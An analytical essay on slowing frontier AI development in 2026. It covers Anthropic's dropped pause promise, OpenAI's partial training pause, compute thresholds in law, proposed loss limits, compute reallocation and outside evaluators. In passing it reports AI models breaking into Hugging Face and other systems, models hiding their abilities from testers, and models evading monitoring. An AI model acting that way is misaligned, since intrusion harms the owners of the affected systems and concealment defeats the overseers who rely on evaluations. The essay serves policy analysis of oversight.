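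By 2025 Anthropic's policy had a wider exception. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own requirements, because its models would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic replaced the promise in February 2026, citing ambiguous test results, the difficulty of securing models against state attackers, and competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense for the company to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the strongest models. According to TIME, Anthropic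 kept a narrower commitment to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The argument depends on how quickly rivals would catch up, and in 2026 they were close behind. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview on the hardest hacking puzzles within about two months. If Anthropic had stopped for half a year, models that strong would probably have existed anyway.

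But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is of little use unless it holds when pausing would hurt the developer. If other developers reason the same way, none of them will pause first. The timing made the decision look worse, because Anthropic dropped the promise only weeks after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, which one critic, Peter Barnett, thought should probably have triggered a pause.

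Anthropic still paused some reinforcement learning later that year, after dropping the promise. But that pause followed its models' break-ins, whereas the 2023 promise was meant to take effect before an incident.

### OpenAI's slowdown

OpenAI slowed down in stages during the summer of 2026. Immediately after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then checked each job separately before letting it resume.

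In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments and had testers attack them. It was delaying its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run until smaller runs provided more evidence about the models' behavior and its safeguards. OpenAI expanded its monitoring of training at the same time.

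Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any part of AI development over safety. OpenAI's framework called for a halt at the Critical level, and OpenAI suspected at the time that Astra might have reached that level. The halt was partial, because Astra jobs that already met the new security standard continued. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI stressed that it was tightening its standards because models were growing more capable, not simply because of the break-in.

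Two weeks is a short time even at the current speed of progress. If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, it grows by about 14% in two weeks (30^(14/365) ≈ 1.14). The run on hold probably mattered more, because it was the largest one planned and had no fixed start date. OpenAI made it depend on evidence about alignment and safeguards, a condition close to the one in Anthropic's 2023 promise.

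Anthropic did not follow OpenAI, saying that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This was a weak argument, since Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins by its own models less than three weeks earlier. The article also reports that both companies were slowing or restricting some releases, but neither was stopping.

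OpenAI released Astra on September 3. That month OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

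OpenAI may have paused a second time. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, wrote on November 30 that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". The two-week pause took place before August 18, so either OpenAI stopped again or Altman and Brockman were describing work still on hold from August.

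OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it had not stopped developing stronger models. The release doesn't show whether the largest run went ahead, because several smaller runs can also produce a better model. The August pause applied to reinforcement learning, so OpenAI was free to keep pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that the loss figures OpenAI published in November show a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further improvement to an unreleased model.

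### Compute cut-offs in law

Lawmakers have mostly used the amount of computation in training to decide which models need scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations). The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act with the same 10²⁶ threshold and a minimum computing cost of $100 million, then agreed to bring the law closer to California's.

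These laws require developers that exceed a computation threshold to assess and report risks, but none of them limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model.

Lawmakers favor computation as a measure because a developer can calculate it from the number of chips and the length of the training run, without testing the model. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Three months is about 7.8 million seconds, so reaching 10²⁶ operations in that time would take about 32,000 of these chips. When legislators wrote the cut-offs, only a few companies could do that.

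On December 4, 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations. The pseudonymous commentator backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that many used considerably less and that Anthropic had clarified that the figure included reinforcement learning. Another commentator, Vladimir_Nesov, replies that the Mythos and Fable models could have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models.

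California's law requires a report for each new frontier model, but a Claude model below the compute threshold does not count as one, so Anthropic could release it without that report. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold, which it probably has. But a company with equally efficient methods and no very large model could fall entirely outside the law while selling a model close to the best available.

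The gap will widen if the thresholds stay the same. Better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵, the EU's threshold, in about 15 months at the sixfold rate, or a little over three years at the twofold rate. Lawmakers can lower the thresholds, but lower thresholds would also cover many older, weaker models that used the same computation less efficiently. California has at least planned for the problem, since SB 53 requires a state agency to review the definitions every year from 2027.

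Efficient training also makes proposed international agreements harder to enforce. backslashN expresses concern that several of them depend on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If such a model needs fewer chips, inspectors have to find and watch many more clusters. backslashN expresses hope that this reading of the figures is wrong.

Researchers also need chips for experiments, so limiting a company's total research computation could slow progress even when limiting the computation for each training run would not.

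### Pachocki's limit on loss

Pretraining loss falls when a developer uses better methods as well as when it uses more chips, so it reflects much of the progress that a compute cut-off misses. A METR staff member who writes as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, therefore thinks loss is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone.

Pachocki proposed in November that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. "We must establish a stopping point," he told MIT Technology Review in an interview quoted by The Rupture Brief. Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a specific milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's example of a milestone, a successor to today's method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.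 The industry would then set further limits in the same way.

He argues that unexpected new capabilities come mainly from models getting better at prediction, so a general measure of prediction may give warning of skills that nobody has thought to test for. He also expects the main ways of checking a model's alignment to get worse as loss falls, because models will notice more often that they are being tested or trained. The limit would therefore stop a developer from making a model more capable while losing the ability to oversee it.

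Suppose developers set the first limit at a loss of 0.70, the upper end of the range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities. A company whose newest model reached 0.72 could still improve that model's reasoning, tools and safety, but it could not train a model with a loss below 0.70 until the industry agreed that the new monitoring method worked. Pachocki left the actual limit and the exact milestone to a future industry standard.

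### Objections to a loss limit

The most obvious problem is that loss doesn't measure progress from reinforcement learning. A tightening limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was the more capable model. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives this as the first of Kaplan's three objections.

Kaplan expects that a limit on pretraining alone would also lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous because it is more likely to teach models to act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic, which has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of its recent incidents. This is a good reason to worry about a badly designed limit, although Anthropic also has a commercial interest in which part of training the industry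 restricts.

Companies' loss figures are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which spreads the total loss on a passage over more tokens and lowers the average per token. Two models that predict a passage equally well might each have a total loss of 200. If the first splits the passage into 250 tokens and the second into 300, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second model.

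Developers could correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens:

$$L_{char} = L_{token} \times \frac{N_{tokens}}{N_{char}}$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens or characters in the passage. If the passage has 1,000 characters, both models now score 0.20. The correction works only if the companies also use the same text, and each currently tests on its own private code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. They seem right, provided the text stays secret and the companies let someone else run the test.

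Gaming is harder to prevent. A company gaming the limit would want its loss to look worse than it was, so that a strong model stayed within the limit. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but it gives zero probability to every Z in the test text. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model's loss is infinite. An auditor would catch this at once. Subtler versions could be much harder to spot, and Kaplan thinks a company could make its loss look worse while leaving the model almost as capable.

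Auditors could read the training code and data, or give the model a little extra training to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. Even then, they might not agree on what counts as cheating. For example, a developer might switch to predicting several tokens at a time because it works better, which would also make the old measure meaningless.

Another objection is that researchers could keep finding better methods during a limit, which their company could not fully use until the limit ended. If these methods doubled efficiency over a one-year limit, the company could then get twice as much from the chips it already had, and it might have bought more chips too. Its next model could be a much larger step than usual, and developers' early-warning tests are worst at handling large steps. A thief or a company that broke the agreement could make the same jump while the others were still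 waiting.

Larsen and colleagues take this problem seriously but point out that nearly every way of slowing AI has some version of it. A company that moves chips away from research can move them back, and one that delays using a more capable model still has it ready to use later. They think the accumulated advances make a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterward does more harm than the extra time did good. Developers might also raise the limit gradually, or never remove it.

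### Qualified support

Larsen and colleagues would support even a simple version of the proposal, in which companies agree not to train models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They prefer other ways of slowing down and expect any lasting slowdown to need more than a loss limit. They find it plausible that reinforcement learning could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably help build something smarter without breaking the limit.

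They want a reasonable third party to judge whether companies comply, which Pachocki's proposal doesn't provide for. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also limited research into better pretraining methods, since this would reduce the stock of unused advances. They favor accepting an imperfect rule because developers could correct it as they noticed people gaming it, whereas no shared rule exists at present. A weak limit might satisfy everyone and make a better one less likely, but they think this risk is smaller than the benefit.

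Mowshowitz calls loss a good candidate for one of several measures and wants every leading developer to publish its figures. At first the figures wouldn't need to be comparable between companies, because changes from one model to the next within a company would already show whether progress was speeding up. Setting a common limit, however, would require comparable figures.

### What Kaplan would measure instead

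Kaplan agrees that shared measures are worth having, and would keep loss as one of them. 凤凰网 lists three others that he wants developers to track:

- the model's overall capability once training is complete,
- its ability to evade monitoring,
- how much AI is speeding up AI research.

The first of these would have correctly ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. The second covers a danger that a general capability score could miss, since two equally capable models may differ in how well they can hide what they are doing. The third matters most to Kaplan, who wants to prevent AI systems from improving their successors without human oversight.

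Each is also harder to measure than loss. A company can make its finished model look weaker by testing it with poor tools or too few tokens. A model that is good at evading monitoring may also be good at hiding that skill from its testers. Estimates of the research speedup at Anthropic ranged from 1.3 to 3 times even after METR had spent eleven weeks there. Developers can measure loss precisely, but it leaves out much of what they want to know. A rule based on several measures would be harder to game than a rule based on one, provided that crossing any single limit triggered it.

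Kaplan thinks these measures could work alongside a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that concerns the period just after a new model finishes training. A rule for that period would delay the model's use. This could give testers time to finish before staff use the model to develop its successor, which is when an advance in automated research would start to compound. The company could still train another model during the delay.

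### Reallocating computation

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's chips that it uses to make models more capable. The company could still use its other chips to serve customers, run safeguards or do safety research. In the paper's example, a company without the limit uses 66% of its computation for capability research, and a company under the limit uses 20%. The company under the limit uses 51% to serve customers, so some of the computation it gives up in research earns revenue instead.

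The company would first log every job on its chips, including who started it, which model and data it used, and whether the results would feed into training. It would then convert usage on different kinds of chip into a common unit and sort the jobs by purpose. Capability work includes experiments on better methods, preparing training data, training stronger models, and using AI agents to help with any of these. About every two weeks, the company would publish the totals, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classed as capability work. An outside auditor would check the result.

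Because the limit covers experiments as well as training, fewer unused methods would accumulate than under a loss limit. Cutting capability research's share of computation from 66% to 20% would leave it with about 30% of its original computation. If researchers' work and computation matter equally to improving methods, a rough calculation suggests that progress on methods would fall to the square root of 0.30, or about 55% of its former speed.

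This may not cancel out the help that researchers get from AI. If AI made researchers twelve times as productive, as Anthropic's staff informally reported in November, methods would still improve about 1.9 times as fast as they would with the original computation and no AI. In practice the limit would slow progress more than this, because the agents that help researchers also run on chips that count toward the 20%.

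The hardest part is deciding what counts as capability research. A project to make models follow instructions more reliably may improve both safety and usefulness, and a company under pressure would have a strong incentive to call it safety work. Dean and Larsen count any job with a positive effect on capability as capability work, but acknowledge many edge cases. A company could also buy computation elsewhere and leave it out of the log.

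Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could verify a real slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate stricter auditing could reduce the error to about 6% even under serious pressure, but nobody has yet tried such a system at full scale. They would start by having companies include the disclosures in the frameworks California already requires, and later move them into financial reports, where false statements carry heavier penalties.

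### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has already published a snapshot of how it divides its computing power. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also measures how much of the company's AI research is led by AI and how well staff oversee AI agents' actions. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to its own risk teams'. These evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as these.

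Embedded evaluators could fix some of the problems with a loss limit. They could check whether a company had changed its test text, look for signs that it had deliberately worsened a model's loss, and learn about a new model before its release. They might also notice a test environment connected to the internet by mistake, which would not appear in a fortnightly table of computation.

METR's investigation at Anthropic this autumn was an early trial of something similar. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose when Anthropic had removed evidence they depended on. Anthropic said its redactions protected information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

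It is reasonable for companies to redact the details of how they are speeding up their research, since competitors would want to copy them. But redaction means that the public has to trust the evaluators' judgment without being able to check it. Using several evaluation organizations would help, because they could disagree. Letting a regulator see the unredacted evidence would also help. For a pacing agreement, the evaluators would also need permission to tell other companies that a limit had been crossed, even when they couldn't explain how they knew.

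### What the companies have agreed

In July 2026, Pachocki and others signed an open letter asking the US government to pace AI development. Axios reports that all the frontier companies had signed a "Pacing the Frontier" letter by August. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* also calls for coordinated pacing. Anthropic expects that its figures for computation and AI-led research would change under such coordination, which implies that the company is not yet pacing in this way.

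The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on September 29, is a voluntary agreement. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. The companies accepted independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining unauthorized access, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. At the same event he backed rapid data center expansion, which will give companies more computation for scaling. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

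The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

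None of these dated commitments limits computation, loss or capability, or requires a company to delay using a new model. Altman hopes to connect the two efforts. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the companies have already agreed under the accord to establish safety standards, and that discussing loss could help. But the standards due in January are internal to each company, so one could include a loss limit while its competitors chose a different limit or none.
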